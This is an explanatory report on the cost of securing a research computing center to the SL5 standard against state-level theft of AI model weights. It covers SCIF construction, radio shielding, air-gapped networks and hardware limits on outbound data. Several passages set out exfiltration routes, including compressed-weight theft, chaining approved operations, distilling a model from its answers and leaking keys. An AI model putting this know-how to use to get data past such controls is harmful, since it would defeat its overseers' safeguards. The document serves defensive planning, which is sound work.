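# What it would cost, and how long it would take, to secure a research computing center against state-level attackers

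## The facility, the attacker and the security standard

A research computing center is a university, national-laboratory or publicly funded facility that runs large computers for many outside researchers. Some proposals would place the weights of the most capable AI models in these centers so that people outside the AI companies could study them. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. A center that held them would become a target for foreign intelligence services, against which an ordinary university machine room has little defense.

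The most demanding standard for this kind of protection is Security Level 5 (SL5), the top of a five-level scale for securing model weights from RAND (2024), a US policy research institute. Reaching SL5 would require changes to a research center's building, network, hardware, staff, monitoring and testing. Nobody appears to have published an itemized estimate of that work for this type of center. The total therefore has to be estimated by applying unit prices to a facility of known size, and which items to price depends on which attackers the facility must keep out.

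### A machine built for sharing

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a research supercomputer as four zones. The computing zone holds the processors and the fast network between them, and the storage zone holds the data. Administrators run the system from the management zone. Users enter through the access zone, which connects the machine to the university network or the internet and checks their identity. It gives them web portals, data transfer and interactive shells (text windows where they type commands that run immediately). A physicist in another country can log in, upload a program that nobody at the center has read, and run it alongside other users' programs.

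Operators may split even a single accelerator, a chip such as a GPU built for AI computation, among several users to keep it busy. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a malicious program can break out of its container into the host machine. If the system fails to clear an accelerator's memory after a job, the next user may also find remnants of the last user's data. On a machine that runs a closed model, those remnants could be pieces of the weights. They also describe a three-way "trust dilemma" for proprietary models on shared machines: users want their data kept private, the model's owner wants the weights kept safe, and the operator has to protect the machine from users' code.

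A secure site reverses nearly all of this. Few people have access, nobody logs in from outside, and code runs near the sensitive data only after someone has approved it.

The case for putting weights in a research center anyway is that outsiders need them for some kinds of work. Most people use a closed model through an online interface that takes a prompt and returns an answer, which is enough to test how the model behaves. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a nonprofit group called the SL5 Task Force, lists the work that needs direct access to the weights: training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning (further training on new data) and mechanistic interpretability (working out what the parts of a model compute). Guo and Tomlinson note that anyone can already study, modify and run an open model locally. Hosting closed weights at a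 research center would extend that kind of study to closed models.

Research centers already run their own AI services, but holding a developer's most valuable asset is a different task. The program for a July workshop held by NIST (2026) includes talks on such services by staff of Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the University of Florida. It also includes a talk from the University of Bristol on bringing an AI supercomputer under a British cybersecurity framework.

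Every extra copy of the weights is another place to steal them. RAND lists less secure copies among an attacker's possible routes, and points out that one such copy defeats otherwise comprehensive security. The center would therefore have to be at least as hard to break into as the developer. Securing the center to SL5 also achieves much less if the developer keeps the same weights at a lower level. Current best practice at frontier AI organizations falls short of SL5, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force's statement of purpose. If a model's weights are already public, RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies.

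### Five levels, five kinds of attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, grouped into nine categories. They sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined each security level by the class it should stop. The levels are cumulative, so a center at SL5 also meets every requirement of the lower four.

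| Level | Attacker it should stop | Who that includes | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making a low-priority attempt | Guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Insider threat program, two independent security layers |
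| SL4 | OC4: standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations they can run more than 100 times a year | Hardware limits on output rate, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

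The same country can appear in both of the last two rows, depending on how badly it wants the target. A state that runs a hundred standard operations a year will commit its best people and rarest tools to only a few of them, and SL5 is for a facility that expects to be the target of one of those few.

RAND is also less confident about SL5 than about the lower levels. It says a system at the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attacker, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the operations in its class. Some of the experts thought that SL3 measures would hold against everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, that some of the measures still needed development, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

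Thiergart and colleagues ask the defender to plan for an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. These people would have expertise years ahead of the public state of the art and could use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The full budget would come to about $330,000 per person per year if the work took three years, which is an assumption because the draft doesn't give an exact duration.

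RAND cites an estimate of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea's total investment in cyber operations. The SL5 attacker may spend more than that on one target. The SL5 attacker's budget also understates its capability, because a state reuses the tools it develops. RAND therefore warns against judging a system by what it would cost to break into from scratch, because the marginal cost is far lower for a state that already has the tools.

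Such an attacker can choose among the routes in the SL5 threat model, which include recruiting insiders, tampering with equipment before delivery, breaking in physically, attacking the network, and exploiting side channels, where information leaks from equipment through effects such as radio emissions. RAND found eight routes that are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. RAND also stresses that spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another. If a center has a perfectly secure network but does not vet its staff, an attacker can still get in by bribing an administrator. The total cost is therefore the sum of all the components, and leaving out an expensive one forfeits much of the value of the rest.

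Weights are large files that a center can keep in one place, which makes them easier to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five attacker classes to know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and which an employee can give away in a short conversation. A center that only hosts another organization's finished model would have less know-how to guard.

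### What the SL5 draft covers

RAND stated that its security levels were benchmarks, not a complete standard. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, set out to write one. Its draft version 0.1, dated March 2026, was written by Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and a contributor listed only as Guy. About 100 specialists from AI developers, government and data center companies took part in the technical work. The acknowledgments name senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but caution that being named does not imply endorsement.

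The draft is a partial overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalog of security controls. An overlay leaves the catalog's text unchanged and adds guidance or specific values for one kind of system. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 possible by 2028/2029, so they included only items with long lead times, such as construction, hardware procurement and building a security organization. They write that many other controls are necessary, including most of those in existing high-security baselines, and they promise a later mapping to Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's cloud standard for secret information. The cost of meeting the draft's requirements alone would therefore be a lower bound on the cost of SL5.

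The SL5 standard is designed mainly for an AI company close to automating its own research, and several of its rules conflict with the way a research center works. The SL5 network has an air gap, meaning no connection to any outside network, so researchers cannot log in remotely over the internet. Systems with direct access to the weights sit in a weight enclave, the most restricted part of that network, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run and interactive coding is forbidden. Interpretability research, one of the better reasons for hosting weights at all, falls inside the enclave, so researchers who normally work by trial and error would have to submit each program for approval first. The wider SL5 network is less restrictive and allows unreviewed experiments in confined environments. Researchers could also work from a remote office over an encrypted link, but that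 office would have to meet every applicable SL5 requirement too.

Many questions remain open, and some directly affect the cost. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building, how much radio shielding the racks need, or whether accelerators with the required security features will be available in time. They doubt that anyone can yet reliably detect data crafted to corrupt a model, and they ask whether even several encryption devices can protect long-distance links against a state.

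Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues updated the web edition of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) on June 4, 2026, and kept the version number at 0.1. That edition has 43 controls in 10 families and the same attacker budget of up to $1 billion. Cosio was on the program at NIST's July workshop with "AI705", an overlay for the secure work areas of AI data centers. MATS, a research training program, says Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centers with AI developers.

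NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, was open for public comment from July 27 to September 25, 2026. It starts from research supercomputers and describes what changes when AI models run on similar machines. For example, an AI data center needs a gateway that handles requests to the models, along with much heavier logging, because an attacker can build an imitation of a model from its answers to large numbers of ordinary-looking queries. Guo and Tomlinson recommend stronger protection at the gateway, hardware that keeps data encrypted during computation, and human approval for critical actions.

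A center could follow all of NIST's draft SP 800-239 and still be far from SL5. The draft covers only the computing environment. It excludes the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff, for which NIST has a companion effort under way. The draft also doesn't specify a class of attacker to defend against. Guo and Tomlinson state that there are no established standards specific to AI data center security yet.

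*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026), a survey by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, similarly found that the drafters of common security standards did not have AI training in mind, and that the standards seldom require enough protection against leaking emissions outside classified settings. The survey assumed a data center with one owner and one tenant. A research center has many users, which makes it harder to secure.

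### Who would sponsor the center

The US government protects its most sensitive intelligence from foreign intelligence services by keeping it in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs). These are rooms or buildings that meet a directive called ICD 705 and have passed accreditation, the formal approval to use a finished facility. The staff inside are cleared, which means the government has investigated them and found them eligible for access to classified information. RAND's SL5 benchmark requires protection equivalent to what this system gives top-secret material.

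A university cannot get accreditation and clearances just by applying. Both exist to protect the government's classified information, and both need a government sponsor with a reason to want them. Weights that a company trained with its own money are ordinarily not classified, so the usual reason is missing. The center can look for an agency that will supply a reason, for instance through a classified contract. A national laboratory that already does classified work is better placed than a university, though the government department that oversees it would still have to agree that guarding a company's model is part of its job. Sponsorship would also restrict who can take part in the research, because US clearances are generally for citizens and many of the outside researchers the center exists to serve are not citizens.

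The alternative is to copy the system privately, as the SL5 draft does. Thiergart and colleagues take the physical rules from ICD 705 and replace each government role with a private equivalent. "SL5-protected information" replaces classified information, a private vetting level replaces the clearance, and the organization's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility.

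Some of these substitutes are better than others. A contractor can build a wall to the government's specification whether or not an agency has asked for it. But private investigators can use only sources they can legally access, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that organizations may need government involvement to vet people well enough to guard against this attacker. They also leave open whether self-accreditation gives meaningful assurance. That doubt is reasonable, because the officer who approves the building works for the organization that paid for it and wants to open it.

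### The example facility

The example facility is invented. Its five numbers are assumptions, chosen so that total costs can be calculated from unit prices.

| Feature | Assumed value | Costs that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing load | 5 megawatts | Power equipment inside the secure area |
| Accelerators | 4,000 | Inspection and testing of chips |
| Servers | 500 | Racks, shielding, hardware checks |
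| Area to secure | 20,000 square feet | Construction, alarms, radio shielding |
| Staff with access | 40 | Vetting, training, monitoring |

Simple division gives eight accelerators and 10 kilowatts per server, and 250 watts of computing load for each square foot of secured space.

The staff figure of 40 is the most awkward of the five. Some experts RAND interviewed thought weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorized to access them is cut to something like the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable. Forty is close to what the stricter experts would want at a company, but it is very small for a research center, which may have hundreds of users. Under the SL5 draft, anyone without the top vetting level needs a continuous escort in the secure area, so a visiting researcher would either take one of the 40 places or occupy the time of someone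 who has one.

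## Building a secure room around a computing hall

Thiergart and colleagues divide a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. A Red Zone holds machines that can reach the protected weights, and a Black Zone has no network path to the weights. Every computer and terminal on the SL5 network must be in a Red Zone. At the example facility, the Red Zone covers all 20,000 square feet, both the computing hall and the rooms where staff work.

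The ICD 705 rules for building a Red Zone are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). The SL5 draft cites the 2020 edition, but the only substantive change in 2021 was a chapter on staff from allied governments, so the building rules are the same.

### Walls, doors and alarms

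The floor and ceiling of a SCIF have to meet the same standards as its walls. The basic wall in the specifications has three layers of gypsum board on steel or wooden studs, with sound-absorbing fill between the studs and sealant along the top and bottom. The builder finishes it from the true floor to the true ceiling. Ordinary office partitions often stop at the hanging ceiling, which leaves a gap above them that someone could climb through.

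Whether a room needs a stronger wall depends partly on what happens to the sensitive material when staff go home. They either lock it in government-approved containers (closed storage) or leave it out in the room (open storage). A computing hall is effectively open storage, because a server that holds weights runs day and night and cannot go in a safe. The SL5 draft requires guards to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes in open storage and within 15 minutes in closed storage.

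The wall of an open-storage room also needs a layer of steel mesh or half-inch plywood, unless the site has what the specifications call security in depth. This means at least one outer layer of protection that improves the chance of detecting an intruder before they reach the SCIF, such as a fenced compound with a controlled gate or a building with its own access controls and alarms. With such a layer, the accrediting official may accept the basic wall and allow up to 15 minutes for the alarm response. A fenced national laboratory probably has this already, but a university machine room in an open campus building probably doesn't, and would need the stronger wall and guards stationed closer.

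All of these walls use common building materials. The specifications also describe a vault, with eight inches of reinforced concrete on every side or a lining of quarter-inch steel plate, but they don't require one for an ordinary SCIF. Existing brick or concrete walls can stay if they are strong enough.

The specifications allow only one main entrance. Thiergart and colleagues add a vestibule at every entry and exit point, with two interlocking doors, multifactor authentication and sensors that detect a second person following the first. Alarm sensors must cover every entry point, and motion detectors the interior. The SL5 draft prohibits windows except where safety codes require them, and those windows must not open.

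The draft also requires Sound Group 3 or 4, ratings of how well the perimeter muffles speech. Muffling speech matters in offices and meeting rooms, but fans drown out most conversation in a computing hall. A center might reasonably ask to relax the rule there, because Thiergart and colleagues let the operator's goals determine which parts of ICD 705 apply. An operator may want to prevent only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and the theft of know-how. Relaxing the rule would save little, since the basic wall already meets Sound Group 3.

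Under ICD 705, the accrediting official can approve a non-standard method if it protects as well as the standard one, although some items, such as approved combination locks, have no substitute. But Spangler and Adler, in *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities*, report significant shortfalls in how the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies apply the directive's risk-management goals. A center that needs government accreditation should therefore not budget as if an official will waive the expensive requirements.

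### Radio shielding, filtered power and shielded racks

TEMPEST measures stop a computer's radio signals and power-line fluctuations from giving away its data. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026), by a facilities security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, compares a finished SCIF to a Faraday cage, a conductive shell that blocks radio signals. In the plywood version of the SCIF wall, the conductive layer is foil between the plywood and the gypsum board.

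The foil is simple to install, but the shell has to be continuous, so each opening needs its own treatment. A metal pipe or cable that passes through the shell can carry signals out. Builders use power-line filters, shielded cables and honeycomb metal vents that let air through while blocking radio waves.

Openings are a much bigger problem in a computing hall than in an office. The example facility's computers draw 5 megawatts, and almost all of that power becomes heat that must be removed through ducts or pipes. The filters have to carry the whole electrical load, which at 250 watts per square foot is many times what an office uses. The specifications call for as few openings in the floor and ceiling as possible, which is difficult in a room that needs this much power and cooling.

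Under ICD 705, a government specialist called the Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority reviews the plans and decides whether the room needs radio shielding. The decision depends partly on how much signals weaken before they reach the edge of the area that the site can inspect, so a remote laboratory with plenty of land may need less shielding than a city campus. Thiergart and colleagues instead require radio shielding and dedicated power conditioning for every Red Zone, and they ban wireless devices.

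They also require shielded racks, built to the National Security Agency specification NSA 94-106, for weight enclave systems that process the protected models. These racks add a second layer of shielding inside a shielded room. Assuming four servers per rack, the example facility has 125 racks of 40 kilowatts each. If the enclave includes all the servers, every $10,000 that shielding adds to the price of a rack would add $1.25 million to the total. Cooling will probably be the hard part, because enough coolant or air to remove 40 kilowatts of heat has to pass in and out of a box that lets no radio signals escape.

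### The Army's cost model

The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) gives a method for budgeting a SCIF before a detailed design exists. The estimator starts with the cost per square foot of an ordinary military office building, then answers five questions about the SCIF. Each answer has one factor for construction and one for security labor. The estimator adds up the two sets of factors separately and multiplies each sum by the office cost. The results are added to the price of the ordinary building.

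For the example facility, the answers are as follows.

| Question | Answer | Construction factor | Security-labor factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 5,000 to 50,000 square feet | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Threat | Category I, the highest | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| TEMPEST | Shielding required | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Location | Continental United States | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Labor supply | United States | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Sum | | 1.50 | 1.40 |

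The sample worksheet for a US project uses an office cost of $252.40 per square foot. Multiplying that cost by 1.50 gives $378.60 for construction, and multiplying it by 1.40 gives $353.36 for security labor. The two add up to about $732 per square foot, or $14.6 million for 20,000 square feet in 2012 dollars. The ordinary building adds $5.0 million, for a total of $19.7 million.

Security labor costs almost as much as the extra construction because the builders have to be watched. A spy among the workers could hide a listening device in a wall or leave a gap in the shielding. The specifications call for a construction security plan before the contract is awarded and state a preference for US companies that employ US citizens. The accrediting official can also require construction surveillance technicians, who screen and inspect what enters the site and monitor uncleared workers. USACE sets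 their observation level at 25 percent in Category I and 9 percent in Category III, the lowest category.

Category I is a debatable choice for a site in the United States. USACE takes the categories from chapters of the specifications that cover SCIFs abroad in the 2021 edition, and its US example uses Category III. But Category I also covers "high vulnerability buildings", and a research center that expects a top-priority operation by a major state has good reason to watch its builders closely. Using Category III instead would reduce the security-labor sum from 1.40 to 1.00.

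### Updating the price to 2026

USACE's formula requires a current office cost per square foot. The US Department of Defense (DoD) guide *Programming Cost Estimates for Military Construction* (2026) uses $503 in a worked example for a 45,000-square-foot administration building. Smaller buildings cost more per square foot. A 20,000-square-foot building has a size ratio of 0.44 to the one in the example, and the nearest entry in DoD's table gives a factor of 1.098, which raises the office cost to about $552 per square foot.

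| Item | Factor | At $252.40 (2012) | At $552 (2026 example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra construction | 1.50 | $7.6 million | $16.6 million |
| Security labor | 1.40 | $7.1 million | $15.5 million |
| Extra cost of security | 2.90 | $14.6 million | $32.0 million |
| Ordinary building | 1.00 | $5.0 million | $11.0 million |
| Total | 3.90 | $19.7 million | $43.1 million |

The updated estimate for securing the room is therefore $32 million, or about $1,602 per square foot, excluding the building. The factors and the $503 figure come from published guides. The size of the facility, the threat category and the use of 2012 factors in 2026 are assumptions.

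The $503 is the least reliable number in the calculation. DoD warns that the figures in its example may not be current, and the example treats $503 as an October 2021 price that must be raised 11.7 percent for construction with a midpoint in April 2027. With that increase, the extra cost of security would be $35.8 million. Official prices as of October 2025 are in the data tables that accompany the separate pricing guide, DoD (2026), and a real budget should use the office cost from those tables. Each $10 change in the size-adjusted cost per square foot changes the result by $580,000.

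Other choices have larger effects. Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest of the 2026 calculation alone.

| Change | Extra cost of security |
|---|---|
| None | $32.0 million |
| No radio shielding | $23.2 million |
| Lowest threat category | $27.6 million |
| Prices raised to April 2027 | $35.8 million |
| 20 percent allowance for a highly complex design | $38.4 million |

Radio shielding accounts for almost $9 million. The 20 percent allowance comes from DoD's guide, which recommends 20 percent for unique designs with highly complex technology and 30 percent for extremely complex or innovative projects. A shielded computing hall seems to fit the first description.

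### Where the model may be wrong

USACE set the bulletin to expire in October 2014, so its factors reflect the construction methods and security rules of more than a decade ago. USACE also meant the factors to produce a rough figure for a budget request, which estimators would refine once the project had a construction security plan.

The sample's $252.40 per square foot was for a 7,500-square-foot SCIF. Unit costs fall as buildings get larger, so applying that rate to 20,000 square feet overstates the 2012 result of $14.6 million. DoD's 2026 size factors would lower it to about $13 million. The 2026 calculation already includes the size adjustment.

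USACE's model is also for offices. A larger room has less wall for each square foot of floor, and a square room of 20,000 square feet has about 40 percent less than one of 7,500. USACE uses the same size factor for both, which may make the estimate too high. But the factors also make no allowance for the filters, pipes and ducts for 5 megawatts, which raise the cost. Starting from the cost of a data center would not fix this, because it would apply the same percentages to generators and chillers that need no shielding.

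DoD's office cost also leaves out some necessary items. It includes the conduits for an intrusion detection system but not the system or its installation, and it excludes cybersecurity, design fees, special foundations, and site work such as roads and utilities. DoD's example adds 5 percent for unforeseen problems during construction and 6.5 percent for supervision and overhead. Applying these percentages to the building and the extra construction, but not to the security labor, raises the total from $43.1 million to $46.3 million.

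### Checking the result

The estimate is 3.9 times the price of an ordinary office building, which fits Fisher's remark that a compliant area costs "several times" as much as traditional office space. This is only a loose check, since "several" could mean anything from three to ten.

The construction trade's rule of thumb for a SCIF is about $350 to $1,000 per square foot. The 2012 total, including the ordinary building, is $984 per square foot, just inside that range. The 2026 total is $2,154, more than twice the top of it. The difference comes mostly from the shielding and the security labor. Without them, the 2026 total is $994 per square foot, still including the building. The rule of thumb probably describes an unshielded SCIF built without intensive surveillance of the builders, which is a much easier project than a hall meant to withstand state-level attackers. It also has no fixed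 date or list of what the price includes, so it is not strong evidence against the higher figure.

Prices of completed buildings can mislead unless they separate the secure area from the rest. USACE gives the example of a 43,400-square-foot brigade headquarters that contains a 7,500-square-foot SCIF. The whole building, including security, costs $10.2 million, or $235 per square foot. The SCIF alone costs about $590 per square foot, including its share of the ordinary building, so it accounts for 43 percent of the cost with 17 percent of the floor area.

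University projects have the same problem when a SCIF occupies part of a larger research building. The building's price also covers laboratories, classrooms and lobbies, so dividing it by the total floor area could make a SCIF look far cheaper than it is. A fair comparison needs the SCIF's own area and cost, which a university may be unable to release because the specifications require builders to protect construction plans and related documents. The published total price of a university building with a SCIF therefore cannot confirm or refute the $32 million.

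### The 2025 change to ICD 705

Two public accounts of a recent change to the rules differ on what changed. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), in *Leasing SCIF Space*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, describe the largest update to SCIF standards since 2010. They write that radio shielding must now be part of the walls, ceilings and doors, and that SCIFs must include a new set of TEMPEST measures. They expect many existing SCIFs, possibly most, to need a complete rebuild. They say defense contractors had to produce compliance plans by the end of 2025 and will have four to five years to carry them out.

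Fisher instead describes a January 2025 memorandum from the Director of National Intelligence that requires all SCIFs in the United States to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. On this account, the main change is a deadline for older facilities that never met the existing standard.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) does not appear to have published the new shielding rules that Stolley and colleagues describe, so their account is best treated as an informed secondhand report. ODNI's directive, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, took effect on May 26, 2010. A later amendment with the same title describes its changes as technical and reflects the creation of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center.

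The disagreement matters less for the example facility than for an ordinary SCIF, because the estimate already includes full shielding. The new rules could still make that shielding more expensive than it was in 2012. An assumed increase in the construction factor for shielding from 1.00 to 1.50 would add $5.5 million to the cost.

Both accounts also suggest that more customers will compete for the same builders and materials. Fisher says the US private sector has more than ten thousand secure areas, though not all of them are SCIFs. Stolley and colleagues expect supply delays for vault doors, specialized seals and foil barriers. A research center that starts work before 2029 would order these parts at the same time as defense contractors trying to keep their accreditation.

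### Retrofit or new construction

Stolley and colleagues warn that a retrofit may cost more than a complete rebuild, because the new requirements affect the walls and internal structure. Their warning is about leased SCIFs, but a research center retrofitting a working machine room faces the same problem, along with others specific to computing halls.

Many computing halls have a raised floor with cables or cooling pipes underneath. The shielding has to go on the true floor below, so workers may need to move the racks and take up the raised floor first. They also have to find every pipe, duct and cable that crosses the new boundary and reroute it or fit it with a filter or shielded sleeve. The designer of a new building can route these lines through a few planned openings, but an older hall may have hundreds of openings from years of upgrades, some missing from the drawings.

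Weight can be another limit, since an eight-inch concrete slab weighs about 100 pounds per square foot and a building not designed for a vault may be unable to support that load. Steel plate is much lighter, at about 10 pounds per square foot, but shielded racks add weight to a floor that already carries dense computing equipment. Some centers would have to reinforce the structure before adding any security.

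An old building may also contain hidden devices. Security staff can watch the construction of a new SCIF from the start, but nobody watched when the university built its machine room or when contractors later repaired the cooling. The center would have to inspect or replace the old walls and ducts before trusting them.

DoD's guide shows how these complications affect the price of renovating a 40,600-square-foot office building, where workers replace most of the interior and the mechanical and electrical systems. The new work costs 47.5 percent as much as a new building, and removing the old parts adds another 9.6 percent. DoD then raises the total by 15 percent because working inside an existing building is harder. The final cost is $396 per square foot, compared with about $603 for a new building by the same formula.

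The renovation costs $1.38 for every dollar the same work would cost in a new building. At that rate, replacing more than about 72 percent of a building by value costs more than building a new one. The threshold may be lower for a computing hall because it has a lot of electrical equipment. DoD estimates that removing electrical systems takes 80 percent of the labor of installing them, compared with 50 percent for most other systems. DoD's suggested allowances for dust protection, limits on noise and power, restricted storage, protection of finished work, and shift work add up to between 8 and 35 percent. A hall full of running servers would probably be near the top of that range, since dust can damage the machines and workers cannot cut the power whenever they want.

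At the example facility, a 35 percent allowance on the $16.6 million of extra construction comes to $5.8 million. A retrofit avoids the $11.0 million cost of an ordinary building, so it would still save about $5.2 million, not counting demolition, structural repairs and lost computing time. It might save much more if the center can keep its existing power and cooling equipment instead of buying more for a new hall.

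The cost of a shutdown could easily cancel that saving. Stolley and colleagues say that SCIF renovation cannot take place while people occupy the space, and the same is probably true of a computing hall whose floor, walls and ceiling all need work. Assuming an hour on one accelerator is worth $2, shutting down all 4,000 accelerators for 30 days costs $5.8 million. The center could keep part of its service running by renovating one section at a time, but it would need barriers between the builders and the live machines, and the work would take longer. A retrofit makes the most financial sense when the hall is already empty, for example after the center removes one supercomputer and before the next arrives.

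## Cutting the network off from the outside

A shielded room gives little protection if one of its cables leads to the university network. Cutting that cable means paying for the equipment and labor to set up an isolated network. The center would also have to stop hosting some research, because most of a research center's users connect through that cable.

### The layout of the SL5 network

Staff behind the air gap still need email and the web, so the center would run a second network in a Black Zone with its own cables and switches. Thiergart and colleagues ban cameras, microphones and video conferencing as well as wireless devices, so a researcher inside cannot share a screen with a collaborator elsewhere.

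Each weight enclave has to stay at one site, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. A developer would therefore bring each version of its model to the center on encrypted drives.

An enclave's accelerators check each program's signature before running it, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could still get data out by chaining together several approved operations that are each harmless alone. They suggest enforcing an approved order of operations, or allowing only larger blocks of code that someone has checked as a whole. Either method would be easier for a company that runs the same training job for months than for a center where every project brings different code.

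A hardware device at the enclave's edge limits how many bytes can leave each second. Because the limit is in hardware, it holds even if an attacker controls the computers inside and nobody has noticed. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the limit, since it depends on the size of the model and on the attacker.

If the center has a second site, such as a remote office, the link to it needs at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in series at each connection, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Any cable carrying enclave traffic outside a Red Zone must also run through hardened, alarmed conduit. This is stricter than the rule for SCIFs, which exempts encrypted traffic. The draft does not settle how to arrange backups for encryptors that block all traffic when they fail.

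Incoming material goes first to a staging area, on machines physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors screen it for content crafted to corrupt or manipulate a model, and people review at least a sample of what the detectors flag. The center records which detector version cleared each file, so it can rescan old files when detection improves. Researchers bring their own datasets and code, so a research center would probably have more varied material to screen than a company running its own projects.

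### How fast a model could leave

The outbound limit works because a model is very large and its answers are small. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, published in May 2025, describes a preliminary version of this control at a working AI company.

A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 1 terabyte. Copying it out over a connection that carries 10 kilobytes a second would take about 3.2 years. At 1 megabyte a second, it would take about 12 days. A token, the word fragment that a language model reads and writes, is about 4 bytes of English text, so 10 kilobytes a second is roughly 2,500 tokens a second, enough for five 500-token answers every second, or 432,000 a day.

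Research on a model's internals produces far more data. For each token a model processes, each layer produces an activation vector, a list of numbers that represents what the model has computed so far. A vector of 10,000 numbers at 2 bytes each is 20 kilobytes, so the link that carries 2,500 tokens of text per second can carry only half a vector per second. The table assumes a model with 100 layers.

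| What leaves the enclave | Size | At 10 kilobytes a second | At 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 500-token answer | 2 kilobytes | 0.2 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| One activation vector | 20 kilobytes | 2 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Every layer's vectors for a 1,000-token prompt | 2 gigabytes | 2.3 days | 33 minutes |
| The whole model | 1 terabyte | 3.2 years | 12 days |

A researcher who wants to compare activations across thousands of prompts therefore has to run the analysis inside the enclave and take out only the result. The result is often small. For example, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept is a single vector, which takes two seconds to send out. Thiergart and colleagues similarly advise combining results inside the enclave and removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave.

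The 3.2-year estimate assumes that a thief takes the weights at full size. According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), an attacker could compress them first and finish sooner. If we assume compression makes the file ten times smaller, the theft would take about four months. The center could bring that back up to 3.2 years by lowering the limit to 1 kilobyte a second, which is still enough for about 250 tokens each second.

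A thief who used the whole link would block every legitimate answer, and users would soon complain. A thief who used only 10 percent of the link to stay hidden would need about 32 years to take the uncompressed model. A limit on outgoing data protects a research center better than a large commercial service, because a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day needs a limit high enough for a thief to take the whole model in about a day.

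In *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, similarly calculates that a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years to leak at 5 kilobits a second. MIRI argues that defenders can therefore tolerate very slow leaks, and that this makes it much cheaper to add defenses to an existing data center. But a 32-byte encryption key would leak at that rate in about a twentieth of a second, and a thief who had already copied one of the developer's encrypted drives would need only the key. The size of the model is therefore a poor reason to spend less on shielding wherever keys are in use.

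The limit also does little to protect know-how. Some of a developer's secrets are only a few lines of code, and RAND notes that a person can learn some of them from a screen. An attacker could also train an imitation of the model on its answers. At 10 kilobytes a second, the link can carry up to 79 billion tokens a year, which is plenty for that purpose.

Part of the remedy is to control who receives replies from the network. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends checking users' identities and letting a message out only in reply to an outside request. Malicious code inside the network could then send data out only when an outside accomplice asked for it.

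*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement, in which the most capable model never sends text to the user. A weaker model outside the enclave writes the text and asks the stronger model questions, and the stronger model returns only a few bits. This would allow a much lower limit, and it might suit someone who just wants a better answer. It would not help a researcher studying the stronger model's behavior much, because the weaker one would write most of the words.

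The outbound limit applies only to the network. Someone could carry the whole model out on a 1-terabyte drive in an afternoon. Under the SL5 draft, large transfers go by encrypted drive, so the 3.2-year figure holds only if the center controls its drives as carefully as its network connections.

Ordinary queries fit within the outbound limit, so people can send them from outside the enclave. Under the SL5 draft, they would still have to use a terminal on the SL5 network, because the air gap rules out a public website. A center that wanted to answer queries over the internet would have to depart from the draft and rely on the outbound limit instead of the air gap. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* allows more options, including rate limits and vetted interfaces, with air-gapped access for the most flexible kinds of work. Such an interface would preserve much of the center's value to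 outside users, but a state-level attacker could probe the connection every day.

### RAND's inference data center

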